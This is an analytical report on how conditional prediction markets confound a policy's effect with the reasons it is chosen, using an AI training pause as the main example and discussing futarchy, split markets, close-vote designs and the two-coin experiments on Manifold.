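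The panellists' written reasons give some support to the weaker conclusion that slowing AI down would help, though they don't show by how much. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt, and a pause could give them more time.

Researchers can get closer to a policy's effect by fixing some of the circumstances in the question. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, gives the median expert's answers:

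| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies keep the weights of their best models, the numbers that make up a trained model, private and block attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. According to the medians, the package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI adds to the risk.

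The researchers asked experts to imagine the same dangerous AI capability with and without safeguards, so a difference in that capability can't explain the gap between the risk estimates of 1.25% and 0.4%. If the question hadn't held the capability fixed, experts might have assumed that governments adopt safeguards when AI becomes dangerous, and the safeguards could then have appeared to do little.

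The question doesn't specify why the safeguards exist. An expert might picture major economies that cooperate well, and so also expect them to detect and contain outbreaks well, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Another might suppose that governments acted only after someone nearly caused an epidemic, which would make the safeguards look worse. The answers are therefore good evidence that these experts consider the package powerful, but weak evidence of its exact effect. They also can't be used to predict what screening would do if the best models' weights were public.

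In other questions from the study, the condition was a milestone in AI progress, and the experts could probably infer more from it. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if, in early 2026, AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do so until after 2030, so they had to imagine a world in which AI had advanced much faster than they thought likely, and probably not only on this test. Some of the increase may therefore come from other things they would expect in such a world. In fact, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025.

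More direct evidence on laboratory work moved the forecasts the other way. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to LLMs from mid-2025 affected people's performance in the laboratory. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

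The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also avoided confusing a policy's effects with those of other measures passed alongside it. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists forecast the effects of six economic policies, comparing a world with exactly one of the policies to a world with none of them. The forecast for a retraining programme, for example, would therefore exclude the effects of a universal basic income that Congress had passed at the same time.

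The economists thought that, if AI progress was rapid, large-scale retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation would raise the share of adults in the labour force by one percentage point in 2030. They gave only a 10% chance that the US would adopt the programme. Congress would be more likely to adopt it after a wave of layoffs, which would also reduce the labour force. If the economists had such a wave in mind, they may have understated the benefit of retraining.

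Whether it makes sense to hold something fixed in a comparison depends on whether it leads to the policy or results from it. Assuming rapid AI progress in both arms helps in estimating the effect of the retraining programme, because rapid progress could lead to both layoffs and the programme. But another of the six policies was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend about $120 billion a year to speed up AI progress. Much of its effect would come from making rapid progress more likely, and a comparison that assumes rapid progress with and without the project leaves that part out.

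Some surveys are designed to find informative questions instead of useful policies. An event can be very informative even if causing it would do no good. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts draw branching diagrams of future events, chosen for how much each event would change a forecast of AI risk. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) hosts ten questions from the project and gives the number of AI experts as 21.

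Readers can also misjudge policy by looking only at cases in which it failed. In August 2025, Metaculus' question collection *Forecasting AI Futures* included one on whether the policy response would prove inadequate if AI killed over a million people before 2050. The forecast from 34 people was 78%. Competent governments would prevent some of these catastrophes, and the question excludes the cases where they succeed. The 78% therefore applies to governments that are probably worse than average at handling AI. It is relevant to planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, but can't show how likely a law passed today is to work.

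### Rewriting a vague condition

Small changes in wording can produce very different forecasts. In the August 2025 collection, 22 Metaculus users gave a 16% chance that by 2030 the US and China would be party to a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. The June 2026 forecast for a treaty to limit artificial general intelligence was 5%. Part of the difference may come from the ten months between the forecasts, but monitoring is also a much weaker commitment than a limit, and a market on "an AI treaty" would cover both.

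The term "pause" is just as vague. The play-money market *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* stood at 4% in February 2025. It would resolve yes if, before 2026, at least one of the three companies cited safety reasons and announced a pause, of any length, on all training runs "above a certain size".

This wording covers seven combinations of companies, from any one of them to all three. A company could meet the condition by pausing only runs larger than any it had planned, or by pausing for a single day. Yet a serious pause might not count. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 applied to training for a particular purpose, not to all runs above some size, so it might not have met the condition even if the deadline had been a year later. If someone used this condition for a pair of disaster forecasts, the "pause" forecast would cover both publicity stunts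 and long halts across the industry, and the other forecast might include real pauses.

A better version would name the companies, what they stop, the dates and the outcome. The thresholds on the right are only illustrations.

| | Original condition | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | At least one of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | All three |
| Scope | All training runs "above a certain size" | All training that takes a model's total above 10²⁶ computing operations, including further training of finished models |
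| Start | An announcement before 2026 | The pause begins between 1 March and 30 June 2027 |
| Length | Any | Each company commits itself at the start to at least 180 days |
| Outcome | None | An AI malfunction kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of damage between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2030 |

The comparison arm would apply if none of the three companies paused any training above the threshold between March and June 2027. All bets would be void if only one or two paused, or if the pauses were shorter. This keeps partial pauses out of both arms. It also means the two arms no longer cover every possible outcome, so nobody can calculate the risk in one arm from the overall risk and the risk in the other.

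The condition depends on what the companies commit to at the start, not on whether they complete the 180 days. A disaster in the third month might lead them to abandon the pause, so if bets counted only when the pause ran its full length, the arm would leave out some of the worlds in which it went badly. The outcome period starts after the last date on which the pause can begin, because otherwise an accident in April could cause the pause and also count as a disaster that happened "if there is a pause".

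The thresholds for deaths and damage come from two Metaculus questions described in the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*. Those questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly, and they exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. The rewritten question should count those disasters, because companies might use a pause to improve their monitoring, and a market would leave out much of the pause's benefit if it didn't count the accidents this prevented.

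The new wording makes clear which policy the price is about, but it doesn't remove selection. Three rival companies are unlikely to stop work together for six months unless something has badly frightened them, while one company may pause for two weeks over a fault it can quickly fix. The new "pause" condition would therefore be met in fewer worlds than the original, and those worlds would probably have been more dangerous before the pause began.

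## Reducing the bias when someone else makes the decision

An analyst who writes a market question about an AI pause usually has no say in whether the pause happens. She can't break the link between danger and pausing by making the government decide at random. But she can choose when the outcome counts, which worlds the bets apply to and which prices to compare.

### Leaving time before the outcome counts

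The easiest precaution is to leave a gap between the deadline for the choice and the period in which the outcome is measured, so that the outcome can't cause the choice. For example, a falling share price can lead a company to fire its chief executive, so Dynomight suggests betting on the price in two years, conditional on the chief executive being fired in the next month.

Waiting until long after the decision to count outcomes doesn't remove common causes. Dynomight imagines a company whose chief executive is terrible at the job. A billionaire has just bought the company, and he is rumoured to hate the executive and to be planning to ruin the company out of spite. Firing the executive would make the rumours more believable, so traders would expect a low share price after a firing, and the executive would look valuable. The hypothetical pause market has the same problem. Even if nobody counts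 a disaster until long after the government decides, the prices for a disaster are still 16% with a pause and 9% without.

The analyst can look for a common cause by opening a second pair of markets on an event that comes before the decision, since the policy can't normally affect it. In the pause example, these markets could be on whether there will be a serious incident before the government decides. They would trade at 75% if there is a pause and 12.5% if there isn't, and the gap would be due entirely to selection. If the two prices were equal, she could rule out this common cause but no others.

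A long gap also leaves out some of the policy's effects. If a pause began in March and outcomes counted only from the following January, a disaster caused by a hurried shutdown in April would not affect any payout.

The analyst can also choose when to read the prices. In his 2002 slides, Hanson recommends telling traders when the decision will be made and using the prices just before it. In the pause example, any incident is public by then, so the gap between the prices matches the pause's real effect. This works only if traders have learned everything relevant that the government will use.

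People can sometimes see afterwards that that assumption failed. If the government kept incidents secret, the disaster contract would trade at 16% when the government announced a pause, then jump to 20% or fall to 4% when it explained why. That would be too late to help with this pause, but it would give people a reason not to rely on the next market about the same government.

### Splitting the market by a confounder

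If the analyst suspects a particular confounder, she can open separate markets for each of its values. In the pause example, an official would record before the decision whether there had been a serious incident, and the analyst would open four markets instead of two.

| Market (invented example) | Chance that its bets count | Price of disaster | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, pause | 15% | 20% | 25% |
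| Incident, no pause | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| No incident, pause | 5% | 4% | 75% |
| No incident, no pause | 70% | 6% | 75% |

The weights come from an ordinary market on the incident, which trades at 25%. The calculation is then

risk with a pause = 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%

risk without a pause = 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 6% = 12%

These are the causal figures, because the weights are the overall chances of an incident and of no incident.

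Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote in their 2004 survey that conditional markets can reveal traders' beliefs about regression coefficients. Splitting a market is like adding a control variable to a regression, and it requires the same assumption that, among worlds with the same value of the confounder, whatever else leads to the policy is unrelated to the outcome. The government in the example pauses after 15 of the 25 incidents. If it had picked the 15 worst, those worlds would have been riskier than the other ten even without a pause, and the difference between 20% and 30% would understate the pause's benefit.

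The analyst can test for this by splitting the incident markets further by severity. If the weighted answer changes, the original split was not enough. If it stays the same, severity is not the problem, but a factor she hasn't considered may still be biasing the answer.

**Splitting by something the policy changes.** Suppose for this calculation that the government's choice is unrelated to how dangerous AI is. A pause cuts the risk of disaster from 12% to 8%, only by making it harder to steal a powerful model. Thieves succeed in 40% of worlds without a pause and 20% of worlds with one. Disaster occurs in 24% of worlds with a theft and 4% of worlds without one.

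An analyst who knows that thefts lead to disasters might split the market by whether a theft occurs in the year after the decision. She would see a 24% chance of disaster if a theft occurs and 4% if none does, with or without a pause. The pause would appear useless because the split leaves out the thefts that the pause prevents.

Such a split can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose that AI technology is dangerous in half of all worlds, with a 20% chance of disaster, and safe in the other half, with a 4% chance. A pause changes neither figure, so the risk is 12% either way. But a pause does cut the chance of a minor accident from 90% to 10% where the technology is safe, while leaving it at 90% where the technology is dangerous. An accident during a pause therefore strongly suggests that the technology is dangerous. In markets that count only if there is an accident, the disaster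 would trade at 18.4% with a pause and 12% without.

Recording the confounder before the decision prevents most of these mistakes, but not all. For example, companies that expect a pause may rush to finish a large training run, and the rush may cause an incident. The incident would come before the decision but still be partly a result of the policy. Dynomight considers the whole approach too risky to recommend. An analyst has to split by everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and by nothing that the choice affects. Dynomight calls this usually hard and sometimes impossible.

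Each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets required, so trading in each one becomes thinner. One confounder requires four markets, three require 16, and ten require 2,048. Hanson's slides describe a similar problem with conditional markets in general: N events form about N² possible pairs, and people who expect to find nobody to trade with don't bother to make an offer.

If traders lack trading partners, a sponsor can provide an automated market maker. This needn't cost much more than before, because only one of the markets will count and the sponsor gets its money back in the others. It is harder to motivate traders to bet in a market that will probably be void. In the earlier example of a market scoring rule, a trader expected to make $3.60 from a correction if her bet counted. The market for a pause without an incident has only a 5% chance of counting, so the same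 correction there has an expected profit of 18 cents.

That market also gets a weight of 75% in the estimate of the risk with a pause. If its price were 6% instead of 4%, the estimate would rise from 8% to 9.5%. The calculation therefore relies most on the price that traders have the least reason to get right. That price is also low, and bettors' taste for long shots tends to inflate low prices.

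Real conditional markets have been thin even without a split. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, describe markets that the Iowa exchange ran in early 1996 on the two main parties' shares of the presidential vote, conditional on the Republican nominee. They knew of no other large-scale conditional markets of this kind. Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts in 39 days, each worth at most $1. Only 465 of those contracts were in the markets for Phil Gramm, a senator who withdrew after ten days.

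### Counting only the near ties

Hanson has proposed a way to deal with confounders that nobody has identified. In an election, bets would count only if the result was very close. A candidate who wins by a few hundred votes out of millions might have lost if it had rained in a different city. The worlds in which she barely wins should therefore be much like those in which she barely loses, even in ways that nobody recorded.

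The same design could apply to a vote on an AI bill. Suppose a legislature with 200 members votes on a pause. In one market, bets on the disaster count only if the bill passes by four votes or fewer, and in the other, only if it fails by four votes or fewer. All bets are void if the margin is larger or there is no vote.

Using the same risks as before, suppose half of the narrow passes and half of the narrow failures follow an incident. The disaster would then trade at 12% if the bill narrowly passes, the average of 20% and 4%, and at 18% if it narrowly fails, the average of 30% and 6%. The markets would correctly show that the pause reduces the risk.

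But the six-point reduction applies only to close votes. In the original example, the reduction averages four points across all 100 worlds and eight points in those where the government pauses. A legislator who expects a close vote can use the six-point figure, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of a pause that passes easily after a frightening incident, or of one imposed in calm times.

A close vote can also change what a policy does. Dynomight gives the example of a candidate who likes to undermine elections. If the other candidate wins narrowly, there may be riots, and foreign adversaries may use the chaos to start wars. The narrow winner then looks more likely to cause a war, even if she would be the safer president after a clear win. Similarly, if an AI law passes by one vote, companies may delay complying in the hope that the next legislature will repeal it, and its sponsors may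 have won the last few votes by granting exemptions. A law with the same title and broad support could work much better.

The method can also be less reliable for legislatures than for electorates, because party leaders can count votes in advance, delay a bill until they expect to win, and press a few wavering members to change sides. A narrow win then reflects the leaders' determination more than luck. Leaders who are determined to pass an AI law may also spend more on enforcing it, and the market's estimate of the law's effect would include the benefit of that spending.

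Past votes can show whether luck decides close votes. If it does, bills should narrowly fail about as often as they narrowly pass. A legislature where 30 bills narrowly passed and three narrowly failed is not deciding close votes by luck. The same check works on the market's forecasts. If traders think a close vote would almost certainly go the bill's way, worlds in which the bill narrowly fails are unusual and may differ in other ways.

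A similar design could work for a laboratory that holds back any model scoring above a fixed limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Bets would count only if the score fell within a few points of the limit. The design would fail if staff could repeat the test until the model passed. A cluster of scores just below the limit would be a sign that they had done this.

In every version, a narrower margin makes the two groups of worlds more alike but also makes it more likely that all bets will be void. If a vote has a 5% chance of being close enough for the bets to count, traders have as little reason to study the question as they do in the smallest of the split markets.

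### Following prices when the policy's chances change

Analysts can estimate a policy's effect without a conditional market by comparing how news moves the price of a contract on the policy and the price of a contract on the outcome. If the news raises the policy's chances by ten percentage points and affects the outcome only through the policy, the policy's effect is the change in the outcome contract's price divided by 0.10.

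Berg and Rietz used price movements to judge possible opponents for President Bill Clinton in the 1996 election. One Iowa market forecast whether Colin Powell, a retired general, would have his name placed in nomination at the Republican convention. Another forecast who would win the most votes in November. Over 137 days around Powell's announcement that he wouldn't run, each percentage-point rise in his chance of being placed in nomination was associated with a 0.044-point fall in Clinton's chance of winning the most votes. Berg and Rietz concluded that Powell would have been a strong candidate.

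Most of the correlation between the daily changes came from 8 November 1995, when Powell announced that he would not run. The correlation is −0.39 with that day included and −0.14 without it. This makes the evidence easier to judge, because we know what the news was. Clinton's price rose that day by 4.66 standard deviations more than the average daily change. But if Powell stayed out partly because he thought Clinton would be hard to beat, his decision was also evidence of Clinton's strength.

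The relationship was the opposite for Bob Dole, who won the nomination. Over 41 days in early 1996, each one-point rise in his chances was associated with a 0.066-point rise in Clinton's. The conditional markets also predicted that Dole would lose to Clinton by an average of 5.2 percentage points, while other active candidates would win by an average of 0.9. Dole lost by 9.2 points of the two-party vote. Berg and Rietz conclude that the Republicans could have used the markets to choose a stronger candidate.

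They don't test for selection, but there are reasons to expect it. Dole's chances rose as the primaries went on, so anything else that helped Clinton in those weeks would make Dole look weak. Like Edwards in 2004, Dole's rivals needed a surge of support to win the nomination, and that surge would probably have helped them in November too. Even after all the exchange's other named candidates had withdrawn, prices predicted a good result if the party nominated someone other than Dole. By then, the party would have done so only after something extraordinary. Dole's defeat doesn't show that he was a weaker candidate than the alternatives, since nobody saw how another nominee would have done.

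*What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?* (Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2003) applied the method to the Iraq war before it began. Contracts on TradeSports paid $10 if Saddam Hussein had lost power by a given date. The paper treated their prices as the probability of war and compared them with oil and share prices from September 2002 to early February 2003. When the probability of war rose by ten percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5%. Going from no chance of war to certainty would therefore raise the price of oil by about $10 a barrel and lower share prices by about 15%.

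The researchers knew of one confounder, unrest in Venezuela, which was also pushing up the price of oil. They adjusted for it using the yield on bonds issued by the country's state oil company. They could do this because they knew what to look for and had a market price that tracked it.

They also say that movements in the Saddam contract didn't cause the movements in oil. They suspect that news about world politics moved both, and claim only that events which raised the contract by ten points also raised oil by about $1. Treating the $10 as the effect of a war requires assuming that the news affected oil only through the chance of war. For example, a discovery that Iraq had more dangerous weapons than expected would have made war more likely, but might also have raised oil prices even without a war.

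The estimated effect on shares depended on the calculation. Comparing the levels of the two prices gave a fall of 2.6% for each ten-point rise in the probability of war, while comparing their daily changes gave 1.1%. The researchers preferred changes over five days, which gave the 1.5%. The contract they used for the probability of war by June stayed between 37% and 80%, so the figures for peace and for certain war rely on the pattern continuing outside that range.

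A later article, *Using Markets to Inform Policy* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009), reports that the relationships held after the original data ended. When the war's immediate consequences turned out better than markets had expected, the industries and countries most sensitive to news of war recovered. This is good evidence that the relationships were not flukes and that traders had a sensible view of who was exposed to the war. It is weaker evidence of causation, because a relationship produced by a common cause can also last.

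**News about an AI pause.** Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe the Iraq war as particularly suitable for this method. An AI pause is less suitable, because the news most likely to raise its chances is also news about AI. In the pause example, an incident raises the chance of a pause from 20% to 60% and the chance of disaster from 10.4% to 24%. Dividing the 13.6-point rise in the chance of disaster by the 0.40 rise in the chance of a pause makes a pause that lowers the risk appear to raise it by 34 points. This estimate is much more misleading than the seven-point gap between the conditional prices.

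An analyst should therefore look for news that affects only the policy's chances. Suppose an influential opponent of the pause loses his seat over an affair, and the chance of a pause rises by ten points whether or not there has been an incident. The price of disaster should then fall from 10.4% to 10%, and dividing −0.4 by 0.10 gives the correct −4 points. But if the price fell only to 10.2%, the estimate would be −2 points, and few markets on rare events are accurate to within 0.2 points.

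The 2004 presidential election shows the same trade-off between clean news and precise estimates. The third debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry probably affected who would win without revealing much about the economy. Over three hours, Bush's re-election contract fell by three points and the S&P 500 rose by 0.1%, barely more than it usually moves in that time. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that a Bush victory would change share prices by between −9.3% and +2.7%. This range was narrow enough to reject the commentators' claim of a 20% gain, but too wide to show whether his victory would be good or bad for shares.

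They also suggested in 2006 that an exchange could list contracts on such an event before it happened, along with contracts on the policy and the outcome if it did. Their example was a sex scandal involving John Edwards's only rival for the Democratic nomination. For the pause, traders would forecast the chance of a pause and the chance of a disaster if the opponent lost his seat, and the analyst would compare these with the overall chances. The estimate would describe the cases in which his departure changed the decision.

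This method fails if the event affects the outcome other than through the decision. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that a scandal about one senior Democrat might damage the whole party. Similarly, the pause's opponent might have been blocking money for laboratory inspections. A change in the price of disaster conditional on no pause would be a warning sign, since his departure should affect the risk only by making a pause more likely. It wouldn't be proof, because that price can also move when the group of worlds without a pause changes. A small error in a price could change the estimate a lot, whether it was accidental or someone moved the price deliberately.

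### Why not ask for the effect itself?

Another option is to ask forecasters directly how much a pause would change the risk of disaster. They could then correct for selection themselves, using everything they know about why governments pause, but it would be hard to decide whose estimate was right.

Suppose two forecasters agree on every price in the original pair of markets, 16% with a pause and 9% without. One thinks the worlds with a pause would have had a 24% risk without it, so a pause lowers their risk by eight points. The other thinks they would have had a 9% risk, the same as the worlds without a pause, so a pause raises it by seven. Both forecasters give the same probability to every combination of government choice and outcome, so any scoring rule that uses only those two facts will pay them equally, even over a thousand similar decisions.

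A sponsor could pay forecasters according to what a panel of experts later concludes, but they would then do best by predicting the panel's opinion, including its mistakes. Paying them for agreeing with each other would reward conventional views. Dynomight points out that a sponsor can reward forecasters for predicting an effect only if someone runs a randomised trial.

Unscored answers can still be useful, but forecasters have less reason to set aside their politics when giving them. Leigh and colleagues found that experts' predictions about the Iraq war varied widely and tended to follow their ideology. Estimates of its direct military cost ranged from $22 billion to $140 billion, though people could at least check later which of those was closer.

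An analyst can make a direct answer easier to check by asking forecasters for the estimates behind it. Someone who says that a pause would lower the risk by four points can also state the chance of an incident, how often the government would pause with and without one, and the risk of disaster under each of the four combinations of incident and pause. A scoring rule can reward accuracy about the incident, the decision and the risk under whichever combination occurs. It cannot reward accuracy about whether anything else influences both the decision and the risk, so forecasters should state what they assume about this for others to dispute.

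## Whether letting the market decide removes the bias

So far, this report has assumed that policymakers make the choice, for reasons that may also affect the outcome. Under futarchy, Hanson's proposed system of government, market prices would determine the choice. Voters' fear after an incident, or a government's secret intelligence, could then lead to a pause in AI training only by changing what traders were willing to pay.

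### The case for a binding market

In the invented example, the disaster contract trades at 16% if there is a pause and 9% if there isn't, because the government mostly pauses after a serious incident. Suppose the government now promises to follow the max rule and pause only if the contract closes at a lower price with a pause than without one. The market closes before anyone knows whether there will be an incident.

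If the closing prices were 16% in the pause arm and 9% in the no-pause arm, the government wouldn't pause in any of the 100 worlds. The no-pause arm would then cover all of them, including the 25 with an incident, so disaster contracts in that arm should trade at 12%. A trader who knows the risks can also make money in the pause arm by selling disaster contracts until the price drops just below 12%. The government then pauses in every world. Disasters follow in only 8% of them, so she expects to make about 4 cents or more on each contract. When the government decided for itself, the same sales would have lost money, because a pause usually followed an incident.

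A binding rule would also fix the election example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, where prices favoured Bush although the election result had no effect on the risk of a North Korean attack. If closing prices rather than voters chose the president, Clinton would no longer tend to win in the worlds where Kim Jong-un stays in power. The chance of an attack would be 2/7 under either candidate, and traders would price both conditional markets accordingly.

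When the market decides, the closing prices are the only direct cause of the policy choice. Anyone who knows those prices already knows the choice, and so learns nothing more about the world from it. This is the best argument that futarchy removes the bias, but it holds only for traders who know the closing prices, and most traders bet earlier. Closing prices depend on what other traders find out before the market closes, and that depends on conditions that also affect the outcome. For an early trader, a policy's approval is therefore evidence that someone will find out something good about it.

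### Two coins

Dynomight made this objection in 2025 with a thought experiment about a bent coin. A trader thinks the coin has a 40% chance of landing heads, so she should pay up to 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it does. In a second version, the seller scans the coin after she buys the contract and simulates millions of flips. If more than half of the simulated flips land heads, the seller flips the real coin. Otherwise, the seller refunds her.

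The contract is now worth at least 50 cents, though her estimate of the coin hasn't changed. She isn't sure how the coin is bent, and the refund protects her if it is bent the wrong way. If she thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, her bet counts only if it is 60%, so the fair price is 60 cents. (Dynomight's formula gives 55 cents, but a commenter pointed out that it credits traders with a profit on bets that the seller merely refunds.)

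The third version replaces the scanner with a market. Other people trade the same contract, and the seller flips the coin only if the final price is above 50 cents. Later traders are less reliable than a scanner, but they are more likely to approve a good coin than a bad one. If they approve a 60% coin six times in ten and a 20% coin four times in ten, the contract is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 cents to the early trader. Dynomight expects the premium over her true estimate to be less than 10 cents in most cases.

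The premium would do little harm if it were the same for every option, but in Dynomight's second example it differs greatly between two coins. An organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher closing price and refund all bets on the other. Everyone knows that coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is one percentage point more likely to land heads, but coin B is the better bet. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid it up, the organiser will flip it, and the bet will pay. If they discover that it always lands tails, they will bid it down, and the bet will be refunded.

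The size of coin B's premium depends on how likely the discovery is. Write s for the chance that traders learn the truth before the close, and assume that the organiser flips B if they don't. The organiser then flips B with probability 1 − 0.41s. B lands heads in a flip that counts with probability 0.59, so

fair price of B = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41s)

The worse coin's price is 59 cents if discovery is impossible, 74 cents if discovery has a 50% chance, and $1 if it is certain. Coin A's price stays at 60 cents because there is nothing left to learn about that coin. A chance of discovery of just over 4% is enough to raise the worse coin's price above coin A's.

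The same difference would appear between AI policies. Traders might know fairly well what a three-month pause would do, while a new licensing scheme might work very well or not at all. If evidence about the scheme could arrive before the choice, its price would reflect the chance to drop it after bad news. A legislator who saw that price and adopted the scheme at once would lose that chance.

### Why a different payout doesn't help

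A theorem by Dynomight shows that, in one kind of market, an exchange cannot restore honesty by changing what the contracts pay. The payout in this market can be any function g(x, F, Y) of the price x a trader pays, the final price F and the outcome Y, as long as bets are void when F is below a threshold c. The trader then gets back x.

The proof compares traders who agree about everything that can affect their payments but disagree about the coin. Here is an invented pair of such traders, with the threshold at 50 cents.

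| Belief | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final price is below 50 cents | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of heads if the final price is 50 cents or more | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of heads if the final price is lower and someone flips the coin anyway | 20% | 40% |
| Overall chance of heads | 40% | 50% |

For either trader, the expected payment is

E[g(x, F, Y)] = P(F < c) × x + P(F ≥ c) × E[g(x, F, Y) | F ≥ c]

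This formula doesn't include the row they disagree on. Both expect the same payment from any bid, so they are willing to pay the same price, although one believes 40% and the other 50%. No payout function can lead each of them to bid what she believes.

Dynomight first required the two traders to agree only about the average outcome when bets count. Traders who agreed on that average could still expect different payments, because a payout could depend on the square of the outcome or on how the outcome varies with the final price. In the corrected version, which Dynomight credits to Baram Sosis, the traders agree on the joint distribution of the final price F and the outcome Y when F is at least c. The conclusion still holds, because one such pair of traders is enough to prove it.

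The theorem depends on the exchange always voiding bets below the threshold. If the exchange sometimes let those bets count, the two traders would expect different payments, and designs with random resolution exploit this. The theorem also requires a real chance that the bet will be voided, so it doesn't apply to someone who already knows the final price will be above c.

One commenter objected that futarchy has no fixed threshold, because each option's price is compared with another's. Dynomight replied that the proof still works if the threshold is uncertain. The commenter then argued that a decision maker only needs the best option to have the highest price, even if the prices are inaccurate, and that a trader's beliefs about cases where one coin isn't chosen can still affect her bids on the other. This is a fair point about the theorem's limits, since it concerns a single market and doesn't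 show that prices will rank the options wrongly. The argument for a wrong ranking depends on the two-coin example.

### Betting on the coins

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money exchange Manifold, turned the two coins into a real market with the odds from Dynomight's example. Coin B's true nature would be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Bets on the coin with the higher closing price would then be settled by that coin's result, and bets on the other would be void.

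According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the exchange's newsletter, traders soon pushed coin B to 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins, hoping to close the gap, but it remained.

Hanson later worked out what the price should be before the reveal. Write α for the chance that the wrong coin closes higher even after everyone knows what B is. Then

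fair price of B = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

B is worth $1 if there are no such mistakes and 96 cents if they happen 5% of the time. A price of 90 cents fits a mistake rate of about 14%, but people betting play money may simply not have bothered to buy at that price.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary traders notice what the refund is worth and bid accordingly, even when everyone can see that B has only a 59% chance of heads. Dynomight acknowledges that once the nature of coin B was public, the prices did reflect which coin was better to flip, so the experiment is not an example of a bad decision.

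The newsletter compares the market to a gerrymandered election and argues that such a result requires artificial rules. Real decision makers don't know the exact odds of their options, they rarely face a scheduled reveal just before the market closes, and they needn't let a single market determine its own resolution. But the exact odds only make the error easy to see. Traders who merely suspected that coin B was a trick coin would have the same reason to overpay for it. The newsletter suggests using the average of several markets, or a council that has pledged to follow them, but this wouldn't remove the problem, because bets on an option would still count only if later traders came to like it. The objection about timing is stronger, because it matters a great deal whether news arrives before or after the prices that determine the decision.

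Manifold users also played rock paper scissors by futarchy against a user called Tumbles. In each round Tumbles chose a move, sent it to a trusted former user, and posted a digital fingerprint of it so that he couldn't change it. He then opened a market on Manifold's three possible moves. The option with the highest percentage at a set time became Manifold's move, and bets on the other two were void. Bets on the chosen move paid out if Manifold won the best-of-seven match. Tumbles could bet too, but not in the last 12 hours of a round.

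Manifold won 4–3. If every decisive round had been a coin toss, it would have won the match half the time, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the prices worked. The contracts also paid on the whole match, so their prices mixed the value of each move with traders' expectations for later rounds. Still, the rules were designed to limit selection. Tumbles fixed his move before the market opened, so the prices couldn't affect it, and the ban on late bets kept him from betting on what he knew about it just before the close.

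### Price, then news, then decision

Hanson agrees that the prices in both of Dynomight's two-coin markets, Bailey's and a later variant, are badly biased, and that basing a decision on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He calls the problem decision selection bias, and he proposes keeping news from coming out between the prices and the decision.

One remedy is to let people who have the decision maker's information trade. In the two-coin market, someone who knows that B always lands heads can buy it until its price nears $1, and someone who knows that it always lands tails can sell it until the price nears zero. The organiser then flips the right coin. This also works for the bent coin if the person with the scan trades before the close. But insiders can only trade on what they know at the time. If the scan happens after the close and can still cancel the bets, the contract is worth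 60 cents instead of 40 no matter who is allowed to trade.

In AI policy, the insiders would include laboratory staff who have seen unpublished test results. Their employers might forbid them to trade, or they might want a particular decision and trade to get it. Hanson alternatively suggests that the decision maker publish the information, which avoids those difficulties, but some kinds of secrets can't be published.

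Another remedy is Hanson's advice to read the prices just before an announced decision. *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the decision maker should measure prices over a short period and pay traders more for information immediately beforehand, so that news comes out before the measurement. This works well for the first coin. If nobody can learn more before the choice, the coin that looks 40% likely to land heads trades at 40 cents, and the seller leaves it alone. With the second pair, if nobody has discovered coin B's nature, its price falls to 59 cents and the organiser flips coin A.

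Dynomight then changed the example so that nobody knows when the decision will come. Each day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market at once, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number does nothing. The decision and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If B is ahead when the decision comes, bets on it count in that half of cases, and also when the reveal comes first and shows that B always lands heads. Its fair price is therefore

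0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 74 cents

This price holds every day before the reveal, including the day the market closes. The organiser therefore flips the wrong coin half the time. With these odds, the error lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same draw could produce a much larger loss. A trick coin with a 43% chance of always landing heads would trade at 0.43 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43), slightly over 60 cents, and would beat a coin with a known 60% chance of heads.

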